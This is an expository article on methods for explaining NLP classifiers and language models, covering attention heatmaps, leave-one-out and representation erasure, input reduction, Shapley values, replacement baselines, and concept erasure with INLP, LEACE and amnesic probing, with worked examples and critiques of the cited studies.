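# Attention weights, input reduction and representation erasure as explanations of language models

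## Text classifiers, attention, and what an explanation should do

Attention weights, input reduction and representation erasure are three ways to explain the output of a neural network that processes text. Attention weights are numbers that many networks compute while producing an output, and researchers have often taken them as a measure of how much each word mattered. Representation erasure means deleting a word or an internal component of the network and recording how the output changes. Input reduction means repeatedly removing the least important word as long as the prediction stays the same, then examining the remaining words.

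People want such methods because inspecting a network's learned numbers reveals almost nothing about why it gave a particular answer, and the answer can have consequences. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, Wiegreffe and Pinter describe a system that uses a prisoner's court documents and arrest record to recommend whether to grant bail. If the recommendation depended on the words "white" or "black", the court would need to know.

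### From a review to a probability

Most of the early work concerns text classifiers, which assign one of a fixed set of labels to a text, such as positive or negative for a film review, or business or world news for an article. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) discusses a review from the IMDB collection whose writer considers walking out after fifteen minutes and concludes "what a waste of time". The paper's classifier gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Most classifiers of that period computed such probabilities in much the same way.

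The classifier first splits the review into tokens, which are words here and pieces of words in most later systems. IMDB reviews average 179 tokens. The classifier then looks up each token's vector, called an embedding, in a table learned in training. The embedding depends only on the word, so "waste" has the same embedding in every review.

An encoder then turns the embeddings into vectors that depend on context. The usual encoder before transformers was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that passes over the text once from left to right and once from right to left, updating a running vector at each token. Joining the two running vectors at position t gives the hidden state h_t. Each token has its own hidden state, but that state can carry information from anywhere in the review.

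The output layer needs a single vector of fixed size, so something has to condense 179 hidden states into one. A simple classifier averages them or keeps only the last. An attention mechanism takes a weighted average instead. A score function φ gives each hidden state a number, s_t = φ(h_t, Q), where the query Q is a vector standing for what the task requires (in question answering, it encodes the question). The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

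α_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

The classifier multiplies each hidden state h_t by its attention weight α_t and adds up the results, h_α = Σ_t α_t h_t. The output layer multiplies this vector by learned parameters θ to get one number, the logit, and the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)) turns the logit into a probability. A logit of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and a positive logit gives a higher probability.

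Two score functions are in common use. The additive one is a small neural network of its own, with learned parameters v, W₁ and W₂:

φ(h_t, Q) = vᵀ tanh(W₁h_t + W₂Q)

The scaled dot-product multiplies the hidden state and the query entry by entry, sums the products, and divides by the square root of the vectors' length m:

φ(h_t, Q) = h_t · Q / √m

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this scaling along with the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. If the entries of both vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance m. With long vectors, the scores therefore spread far apart, the softmax puts nearly all the weight on one position, and the gradients used in training become tiny. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why unscaled dot products did worse than additive attention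 on long vectors. They preferred the dot product for its speed. Dividing it by √m brings the variance back to 1.

A film review comes without a question, so it is not obvious what the query Q should be. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) drops the query term from the additive formula, leaving vᵀ tanh(W₁h_t). Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, reached nearly the same expression by learning one vector in training and treating it as a permanent query, "what is the informative word". In both cases, the classifier applies the same test of relevance to every review.

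### A worked example

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the score function gives their hidden states scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives the attention weights. Suppose also that θ · h_t, the amount each hidden state would add to the logit if it had all the weight, is 0.5, 3.0 and 0.0 for the three tokens. The output layer is linear, so the logit is the sum of these values, each multiplied by its attention weight.

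| Token | Score | Attention weight | Push at full weight | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.665 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| Second | 1 | 0.245 | 3.0 | 0.734 |
| Third | 0 | 0.090 | 0.0 | 0.000 |

The logit comes to 1.067 and the probability of the positive label to 0.744. A heatmap, which shades each word according to its attention weight, would show the first token as by far the darkest. Yet more than two thirds of the logit came from the second token. An attention weight measures how much of a hidden state goes into the sum, but not what effect that hidden state has on the logit.

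A further difficulty is that each weight belongs to a hidden state, not to a word, although the table labels its rows as tokens. When the left-to-right pass of a BiLSTM reaches "good" in "not good", it has already read "not", so the hidden state at "good" may well carry the negation. Shading "good" would then credit the wrong word, or too few words. Wiegreffe and Pinter give an invented example: the vector at "movie" might consist of 80% "movie" and 20% "the" and "good", so a high weight there does not show that "movie" mattered. Jain and Wallace likewise warn that an encoder can mix its inputs in arbitrary ways, so a heatmap over the original words may mislead. A transformer repeats this mixing in every layer, which further weakens the link between position and word.

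### How heatmaps came to count as explanations

Attention was introduced to improve neural machine translation. Earlier neural translators compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector and produced the translation from that, and their quality fell sharply as sentences got longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector per source word and computed a new weighted sum of these vectors for each output word, with weights computed from additive scores. Among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

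Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the attention weights as a grid, with English words along one side and French words along the other, and took the bright cells to show which source positions had mattered for each French word. In one plot, "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne", and the bright cells run backwards, pairing "zone" with "Area". In another, the French article "l'" has weight on both "the" and "man", which is correct because the form of a French article depends on the noun. Anyone who knows both languages can check such a grid, because there is a right answer about which word translates which. The same paper describes each source vector as holding information about the entire sentence, with a strong focus on the words near its own position. This mixing was therefore known, but it did little visible harm in translation.

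Researchers then began reading the weights on tasks that have no such check. Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, built a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and presented its attention weights as a demonstration that it reasons over pairs of words and phrases. A year later, Yang and colleagues used attention to classify reviews and wrote that it "provides insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision". Their heatmaps of Yelp reviews highlight "delicious", "amazing" and "terrible". Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding*, similarly printed shaded one-star and five-star reviews and called interpretation of the result "quite straight forward". Vaswani and colleagues mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit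 of the transformer.

Besides visualizing the weights, Yang and colleagues showed that the weight on "good" tends to rise with a review's star rating, while the weight on "bad" tends to fall. This is decent evidence that the weights respond to context, but not that the output depended on them. Their accuracy figures are a reason for some caution. On Yelp reviews from 2013, the model scored 68.2% with learned weights and 67.0% with an ordinary average of the hidden states. Attention helped, but the network did nearly as well without any way of favouring "delicious" over "the" in the sum.

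The straightforward reading of attention weights as measures of importance has lasted. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) describes a weight as "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is". Taken literally, this is about vectors, though readers of heatmaps take it to be about words. The reading was already contentious by then. Jain and Wallace had reported evidence against it in 2019, and *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) had disputed their tests. The debate had produced enough literature for *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) to survey.

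### Scores that do not come from attention

An attribution gives each token a score meant to measure how much it mattered to one output. Attention weights are one candidate for this score. Two other candidates apply to nearly any network, with or without attention, and were the main points of comparison in the dispute.

Gradient importance uses the derivative of the output with respect to a token's input vector, which measures how fast the output would change if that vector changed very slightly. Jain and Wallace drop the sign, so that a word counts as important whether it raises or lowers the output, and they hold the attention weights fixed while taking the derivative. With the weights fixed, the derivative of the logit with respect to a hidden state h_t is α_t θ, whose size is proportional to the attention weight. The derivative with respect to a word need not be proportional to that word's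 attention weight, because changing one word changes many hidden states.

Leave-one-out is a cruder method that deletes one token, runs the classifier again, and records how much the output changes. Suppose that deleting a token in the three-token example left the remaining hidden states and scores unchanged, which generally would not happen in a BiLSTM. Removing the second token would then lower the probability of the positive label from 0.744 to 0.608, while removing the first would raise it to 0.900. The probability would rise even though the first token adds 0.333 to the logit, because removing it frees attention weight for the second token. The first token therefore ranks highest by size of change, but the second ranks highest by contribution to the logit. The two scores measure different things, which is why Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth for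 evaluating attention.

Comparing scores and outputs takes three further measures:

- Total variation distance (TVD) is half the summed absolute difference between two output distributions, and runs from 0 for identical outputs to 1. Deleting the second token above moves the output by a TVD of 0.136.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of attention weights are, by averaging the divergence of each from the midpoint between them, and it reaches at most about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Swapping the two largest weights in the example gives a JSD of about 0.10.
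- Kendall's tau compares two rankings by taking the share of pairs that they put in the same order and subtracting the share that they put in opposite orders, so that 1 means full agreement, 0 no relation and −1 complete reversal. Between the attention weights and the contributions in the table, tau is 0.33: two pairs of tokens agree and one does not.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

These measures leave open what an explanation should achieve. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. Wiegreffe and Pinter imagine a weather system whose explanation for predicting rain is that the god of thunder is angry.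 If the system really works that way, the explanation is faithful but not at all plausible, and the system's designer would very much want to know about it.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the opposite case with an invented classifier that comes with a rigged heatmap. The heatmap highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People shown these highlights learn to trust the sensible-looking ones and make better decisions. The highlights are useful and look convincing half the time, but none of them accurately describes what the classifier used, so the method would pass a study that measured only how well people performed.

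The case is artificial, but the error it guards against is easy to make. A heatmap that shades "waste" in the IMDB review looks right because a human reader would have picked the same word, but that doesn't show that the model relied on it. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, since anyone able to tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparison with the correct labels, because a method has to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation of it, which may be worse than no explanation.

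Tests of faithfulness therefore have to be run on the model itself, and existing tests rest on assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg describe but don't endorse. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be wrong about at least one. Another is that a model reasons similarly whenever it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. Deletion tests need a stronger assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently of the rest. If so, a heatmap can be checked by deleting the words it marks as important, which should change the output. But words don't always contribute independently. In "not good", for example, the effect of "good" depends on "not".

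An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a critic who searches long enough can find inputs on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail if a single counterexample is enough to reject it. They call instead for degrees of faithfulness, judged for a given model, task or region of inputs. A method might then be good enough for explaining how a model classifies the sentiment of film reviews but useless for explaining how it answers questions.

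## Erasing words, vector dimensions and hidden units

Leave-one-out is the simplest case of a more general method. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words, single entries of word vectors, and single hidden units, which are the numbers a network computes in its intermediate layers. They measured how much worse the network did after each erasure.

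Their measure starts from the loss S(e, c) = −log P(c), where P(c) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label c of example e. The loss is 0 when the network is certain of the correct label, and it grows as that probability falls. Li and colleagues delete a word, or set a dimension or unit d to zero, and compute the loss again. The importance of the erased part is the relative rise in loss, averaged over a set of examples E:

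I(d) = (1/|E|) Σ_e [S(e, c, ¬d) − S(e, c)] / S(e, c)

The formula printed in the paper has the subtraction reversed, which must be a slip. In that form no score could exceed 1, yet the paper's tables list a score of 104. The tables also contain no score below −1, which is the lowest possible value of a relative rise. With the sign used here, a score of 1 means that the loss doubled, and −0.9 means that erasing the part removed nine tenths of the loss.

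Because the score is based on the correct label, a word that supports that label can score high even when the network predicts a different one.

### Vector dimensions and hidden units

Li and colleagues trained small networks on eight word-level tasks, such as tagging parts of speech, recognizing names and predicting how often a word occurs in Wikipedia. They represented each word as 50 numbers taken from word2vec or GloVe, two widely used sets of ready-made embeddings.

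With GloVe vectors, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When Li and colleagues removed it and retrained the networks, dimension 26 became dominant instead. Importance spread over most of the other dimensions only after they removed both. Accuracy hardly changed. Part-of-speech tagging accuracy was 91.2% with all dimensions, 91.5% without dimension 31, and 91.4% without either.

Dimensions 31 and 26 both correlate with word frequency. The size of a word's entry in dimension 31 accounts for 55% of the variance in frequency, and the size of its entry in dimension 26 accounts for 27%. The error on the frequency task rose from 0.349 to 0.413 after the removals, although Li and colleagues write that performance does not drop.

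Zeroing a dimension in a trained network shows whether that network relies on it, but finding out whether the task requires the dimension means retraining without it. The trained network relied on dimension 31, but the task did not require it, because other dimensions carried enough of the same information. Zeroing one dimension therefore does not erase word frequency from the vectors. Erasing it requires concept erasure, which targets a property wherever it is stored.

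In the part-of-speech network, a few input dimensions had high importance, while the hidden units in higher layers had lower, more even scores. Li and colleagues conclude that the final decision is more robust to a change in any single unit in those layers. That is fair, but the network still uses a layer whose units all have low scores, since everything the output depends on passes through it.

### Sentiment words and errors

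For whole words, Li and colleagues used film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, with five grades from very negative to very positive. They compared a plain recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, which adds learned gates that control what the running vector keeps, and a BiLSTM. The three classified 45.3%, 50.1% and 52.6% of sentences correctly. For a few sentiment words, the average importance, rounded, was:

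| Erased word | RNN | LSTM | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.7 | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| greatest | 0.7 | 5.6 | 9.5 |
| worst | 1.0 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| hated | 4.3 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| disaster | 0.02 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| love | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

"Masterpiece" was the BiLSTM's top-ranked word, with a score of 104. It scored 32 in the LSTM and 3.3 in the RNN. Li and colleagues suggest that gates help a network focus on words that carry sentiment.

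Some of the BiLSTM's lead could also come from how the score is calculated. The score divides by the original loss, so the same drop in probability produces a much higher score when the network starts out confident in the correct label. If erasing a word lowers that label's probability from 0.99 to 0.90, the score is about 9.5, but a drop from 0.60 to 0.51 scores only 0.32. More accurate networks, such as the BiLSTM, tend to be more confident in the correct label, which could raise their scores.

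Negative scores are perhaps the method's most useful output, since they identify words that misled the network. The BiLSTM's most negative score was −0.90, for "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a review labeled negative. The network evidently treated praise for one actress as praise for the film. It made a similar mistake with "i should be enjoying this", and the opposite one with "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", where "bonehead" counted against a very positive review. Li and colleagues sort such errors into types, including concessions, irony, and sentiment words that merely describe the plot.

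Some entries in these lists don't fit that account. "Brimful" has a strongly negative score for both the LSTM and the RNN in a neutral review that consists of that word and a full stop. Erasing the word leaves only the full stop, which both networks classify as neutral, so the loss falls. The score is therefore weak evidence of how the networks process "brimful".

### The fewest words that flip a decision

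Scores for single words cannot show which phrases determine a model's decision. Li and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's top-ranked label. An exact search would have to try every subset of the words, and a 120-word review has about 10³⁶ subsets.

They trained a second network to approximate the search by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to receive more reward. The second network decides whether to remove each word in the review, while the classifier stays fixed. If the label changes, the reward is 1/|D|, where |D| is the number of words removed, so removing two words gives twice the reward of removing four. If the label stays the same, the reward is 0. A penalty for each switch between keeping and removing words within a sentence encourages the network to remove unbroken phrases. Removing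 three adjacent words from the middle of a sentence requires two switches, while removing three scattered words requires six.

Li and colleagues started with about 870,000 TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which rate separate aspects of a hotel from 1 to 5. Guests who like a hotel tend to rate everything highly, so for each of four aspects (rooms, service, value and location) they selected the 50,000 reviews whose rating for that aspect differed most from the review's other ratings. They explained two classifiers, a BiLSTM and a memory network that applies attention to both words and sentences.

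In the published examples, the erased words are mostly opinions about the aspect being rated. Changing the BiLSTM's rating required erasing more words than changing the memory network's, and the erased passages sometimes concerned other aspects. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the memory network is the better model. It was more accurate, scoring 39.4% on rooms against the BiLSTM's 29.8%, but random guessing among five ratings would score 20%. The evidence for the search is thin, with only four sample reviews per classifier and no average for the number of words removed. A longer list of erased words might also result from a poor search rather than a worse classifier. Any change of label counts as a flip, so moving a rating from 4 to 5 counts the same as moving it from 4 to 1.

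Later methods flip decisions by editing words as well as deleting them. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, tested five of these methods on a classifier built from BERT, a transformer trained largely to fill in missing words. Established methods that use the classifier's internals to help substitute words reliably flipped the label. Newer methods based on large language models produced more natural text but often failed to flip the label.

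### When erasing a part changes nothing

A large effect shows that the network's output depended on the erased part, at least in comparison with whatever replaced it. A small effect does not show that the part was unused. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive if it contains "superb", "moving" or both, and 0.5 otherwise. The review "a superb, moving film" gets 0.95, and it still gets 0.95 if only one of the two words is erased, so leave-one-out gives both words a score of 0. But these are the only words that affect the classifier's output, and erasing both lowers the probability by 0.45.

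Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives their standard example, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time identifies neither as a cause. Such cases are rare in daily life, but Mueller argues that they are more likely in neural networks, because a layer contains many units and some are likely to do similar work. Engineers can often prune a large part of a network without significant loss in performance, which also suggests redundancy.

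Researchers have also found attention heads (the parallel attention mechanisms within a transformer layer) that have little effect until another head is erased, and then take over its function. Erasing one head at a time identifies the main head but misses the backup. The GloVe result looks similar, but those networks had to be retrained before dimension 26 became dominant, whereas a backup head takes over without retraining.

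Mueller notes that backup heads are documented, but that as of 2024 nobody had shown units in a large language model that simultaneously overdetermine an output, as the two rocks do. When several units promote the same output, their effects usually add up, in which case erasing any one of them has a measurable effect. Overdetermination is more plausible with words, because a reviewer who dislikes a film tends to say so more than once.

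Hidden units can also matter without affecting the output directly. Pythia 70M, a small language model, predicts "4" as the next item in a numbered list that has reached 3. An earlier analysis kept only components whose erasure changed this prediction. It found one that represents "the next number", but none that feed into it. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring effects on that component instead of on the prediction, and found upstream components that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. The first analysis had missed them because erasing them changed the final output too little, but they explain how the network comes to represent "the next number".

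Mueller proposes erasing parts in combination, and also switching parts on where they are normally inactive to see whether they can produce the behaviour alone. In the two-word example, adding "superb" to a review with neither word raises the probability by 0.45, an effect that erasing the word had hidden.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, combines all such comparisons into one score per word. It was devised to divide the winnings of a team fairly among its players. Here the players are words, and v(S) is the classifier's output when only the words in the set S are present. Start with none of the words, add them back one at a time, and note how much each one raises the output when it arrives. The Shapley value of a word is its average contribution over all possible orders. For a text with n words, the formula is:

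φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out word i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. The example has two orders. "Superb" contributes 0.45 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.225. "Moving" has the same value, and the two values add up to the full 0.45.

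Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, give the usual argument for dividing credit by Shapley value. A word that never changes the output should get a score of 0. Two words that always have the same effect should get equal scores. If the output is the sum of two quantities, a word's score should be the sum of its scores for each. Only the Shapley value meets these three conditions and also divides the whole output among the words. They also prove that leave-one-out scores are not Shapley values outside degenerate cases. Leave-one-out covers only the orders in which the word is added last, which are 1/n of all possible orders of n words.

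The fairness conditions are reasonable, but the Shapley value still doesn't completely describe what the classifier does. If the rule instead gave a probability of 0.95 only when both "superb" and "moving" are present, and 0.5 otherwise, the word added second would contribute 0.45 and the first nothing, so each word would again get 0.225. The Shapley values are therefore identical for a classifier that needs either word and one that needs both. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two classifiers, giving each word 0 in the first case and 0.45 in the second, but neither score can replace the other. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) works through the same contrast for the words of a prompt, and describes removal as a measure of necessity in the full context.

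The case where both words are needed is common in language. As *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) points out, "not" has no sentiment by itself but modifies other words. An interaction score captures this by treating pairs as units. For two words, it is the output with both, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. That gives −0.45 when either word suffices and +0.45 when both are needed. *Faith-Shap* (2022) applies a score of this kind to a review whose writer was "blown away". The pair "blown" and "away" scores 0.293, about twice the score of "blown" alone.

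Leave-one-out runs the classifier once on the full text and once more for each word. Exact Shapley values are much harder to compute because they need a run for every subset of words, which is about a million runs for a 20-word sentence. Researchers therefore estimate them by sampling random orders or subsets, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that these estimates can be loose.

### What takes the place of an erased part

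All these scores compare the original text with one that lacks something, and a network must still receive some input where the missing part was. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 explanation methods differ in only three choices: how to remove a part, which output to measure, and how to combine the results. Moving from leave-one-out to Shapley values changes the last of these. The first matters just as much, because it determines the text with which the original is compared. Take the word "hot" in "hot air balloons":

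| What happens to "hot" | The original output is compared with the output for |
|---|---|
| Deletion | The shorter text "air balloons" |
| Zeroing its vector | A text with a vector that may belong to no word |
| A mask token, which stands for a missing word | A text with a symbol that the classifier may never have met in training |
| Random words from the dataset | Texts in which an arbitrary word precedes "air balloons" |
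| Likely words, averaged | Texts with the words that usually precede "air balloons" |

The last option is input marginalization. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* because the cruder replacements create out-of-distribution inputs, unlike anything in the training data. Their classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, their version of zeroing, lowered this to 0.890, so the comma seemed to matter. Kim and colleagues suspect that the probability fell only because the altered input was unusual.

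They instead have BERT estimate how likely each word w is to fill the gap, and average the classifier's outputs with those likelihoods as weights:

p(y | x without word i) = Σ_w p(w | x without word i) · p(y | x with w in position i)

In the example, replacing the comma with "not" would cut the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002, so it has little influence on the average. Over 500 explanations, input marginalization gave an average score of 0.053 to words that human annotators had tagged as neutral, while zeroing gave them 0.175. The lower scores make the explanations more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful, since a classifier may well respond to neutral words.

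In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found a serious flaw in input marginalization. In one of their examples, BERT assigns a probability of 99.97% to "hot" as the word before "air balloons". The average therefore consists almost entirely of the original output and cannot differ from it by more than 0.0003, however the classifier uses "hot". When they randomized the weights of the classifier's last layer, the score stayed near zero in all three trials. The problem is widespread, because BERT predicted the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time on their three datasets. In tests chosen to favour neither method, they found no evidence that input marginalization is better than plain deletion.

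A score near zero for "hot" means that the word adds almost no information given the rest of the sentence. But scores for predictable words hardly depend on the classifier, so they reveal little about what it used.

Pham and colleagues also doubt that deleting a single word does much harm, since it lowered accuracy by only 1.1 to 4.9 points, depending on the dataset. Deleting about half the words, as the popular explanation method LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26 points, and in that setting BERT's replacements slightly improved the explanations on some tests. The choice of replacement should therefore matter more for Shapley values than for leave-one-out, because the subsets used to compute a Shapley value lack about half the words on average.

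Hidden units raise the same issue. Mueller regards setting a unit to zero as unprincipled unless zero is its normal resting value. One alternative is to set the unit to its average over many texts, but this can also be unnatural. If the activities of two units always lie on a circle, their average is the centre, a pair of values that never occurs. Another option is to copy the unit's value from a chosen second text. For example, copying the value from "The managers" when the model reads "The manager", and measuring the effect on its choice between "is" and "are", shows whether the unit carries the number of the subject.

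Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept that a replacement causes the change in output that follows it. But they argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that when the new input is unfamiliar to the model, the score partly reflects things no reader has in mind. Suppose that a BERT classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and an explanation replaces each word with the mask token. Every score then depends on the classifier's output for the mask token by itself. The token never occurred in the classifier's training data, so that output comes largely from the starting weights and other accidents of training.

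Hase and colleagues propose adding texts with randomly erased words to the training data, so that the classifier learns to handle missing words. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. However, the method requires the ability to train the classifier, and the explanations describe the newly trained classifier, which may reach its decisions differently from the original.

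## Erasing a linguistic property from hidden states

Concept erasure tests whether a network uses a property such as part of speech. It edits the hidden states so that a chosen kind of classifier can no longer tell nouns from verbs, while changing as little else as possible, and the network then continues from the edited states. If the output gets worse, the network presumably relied on the property. Deleting words cannot test this, because deleting a noun also removes its meaning. Zeroing single vector dimensions doesn't help much either, because other dimensions can carry the same information, as with word frequency in GloVe. Researchers also erase gender, often to stop a classifier's decisions from depending on it.

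Erasure grew out of probing, which trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from hidden states. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on the last layer of BERT. It identified the coarse part of speech of 92% of tokens, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common tag.

A successful probe shows that information about a property is available in the hidden states, but not that the network uses it. If a hidden state identifies the word "river", a probe can learn that the word is a noun even if nothing later in the network treats nouns as a group. Elazar and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang (2019), who found that probes can learn even meaningless labels assigned to words.

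### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, used probes to find what to erase. For two classes, a linear probe computes the score w · h plus a constant, where w is a learned vector, and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Only the part of h that lies along w affects the score. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes that part by multiplying every hidden state by a matrix P:

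P = I − wwᵀ / ‖w‖², so that Ph = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

Since w · Ph is zero for every h, the probe now gives all tokens the same score. Other directions may still encode the property, so INLP trains a new probe on the projected vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats these steps until no probe beats guessing the most common label. With more than two classes, a probe has one direction per class, and each round removes all of that probe's directions.

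Suppose that four words have hidden states of only two numbers:

| Word | Original state | INLP, round 1 | INLP, round 2 | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river (noun) | (0, 4) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| idea (noun) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| sing (verb) | (−2, −2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| bring (verb) | (0, −4) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |

The linear probe that separates the classes by the widest margin has w = (1, 1). It gives both nouns a score of 4 and both verbs a score of −4. For "river", INLP subtracts (4/2)(1, 1) = (2, 2), which leaves (−2, 2). After this round "idea" and "sing" have the same vector, but a new probe with w = (−1, 1) still classifies three of the four words correctly. Removing that direction moves all four words to (0, 0), so their vectors no longer encode part of speech or anything else about them.

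Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so they can lose many and still be useful. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe vectors for words with a male or female bias. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%. Choosing the directions by hand worked much less well. Removing ten differences between pairs such as "she" and "he" left accuracy at 80.7%, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP.

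### LEACE

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced the repeated training with a single calculation. They prove that a property is linearly erased exactly when every class has the same mean vector. Linearly erased means that no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, such as the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers. A convex loss averaged over a class is never lower than the loss at the average prediction for that class, and a linear predictor's average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class mean. If the means are equal, that prediction is the same for every class, so guessing it every time does at least as well as using the predictor.

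Many edits make the means equal. LEACE is the one that moves the vectors the least, in mean squared distance, among all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant):

r(h) = h − W⁺ Π W (h − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the hidden states, and W rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction. Π keeps only the directions that correlate with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling to give the part of h to subtract.

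In the four-word example, the nouns have mean (1, 3) and the verbs (−1, −3). The formula reduces to subtracting (h₁ + h₂)/4 times (1, 3), where h₁ and h₂ are the two numbers in the state. This shifts the nouns by (−1, −3) and the verbs by (1, 3). Each noun then has the same state as one of the verbs, but "river" and "idea" still have different states. The mean squared change is 10, compared with 12 for two rounds of INLP.

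An ordinary perpendicular projection that removes the difference between the means also gives the linear guarantee, with a change of 10.4 in the example. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of projection on gender in word vectors. A single projection erased gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the nearest neighbours of unrelated words less.

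### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues used INLP to find out which properties BERT needs for predicting words. They erased six properties, one at a time, from the last hidden layer of BERT-base and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, since almost any large edit does some harm. In the main experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any edit was 94%. All figures below except the number of directions are percentages:

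| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random control | Word accuracy, property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (subject, object and so on) | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
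| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The result for coarse part of speech is the most convincing. Removing 264 directions that predict part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 points for 264 random directions. A probe also detects phrase boundaries well above the base rate, but erasing them did not lower accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but no longer in the last one.

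Elazar and colleagues also conclude that dependency labels are important, but the evidence is weak. INLP removed 738 directions from BERT-base's hidden states, which have only 768 dimensions. This lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing random directions lowered it by 82. When they repeated the test with the target word masked, both kinds of removal gave the same accuracy, 4.67%.

The paper's best-known claim is that probe accuracy does not predict how much word accuracy drops when a property is erased. The rank correlation between the two was close to zero (p = 0.87), but it covers only six properties, and raw probe accuracy is a poor measure of how readable a property is. Named-entity type has the highest accuracy in the table mainly because 86% of tokens share one label. If readability is measured as the probe's gain over guessing the most common label, its rank correlation with the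 drop in word accuracy is 0.77 in the same table. The phrase boundaries are therefore better evidence than the correlation. They show that a readable property can be unnecessary at the layer where a probe finds it, but not that readability and use are generally unrelated.

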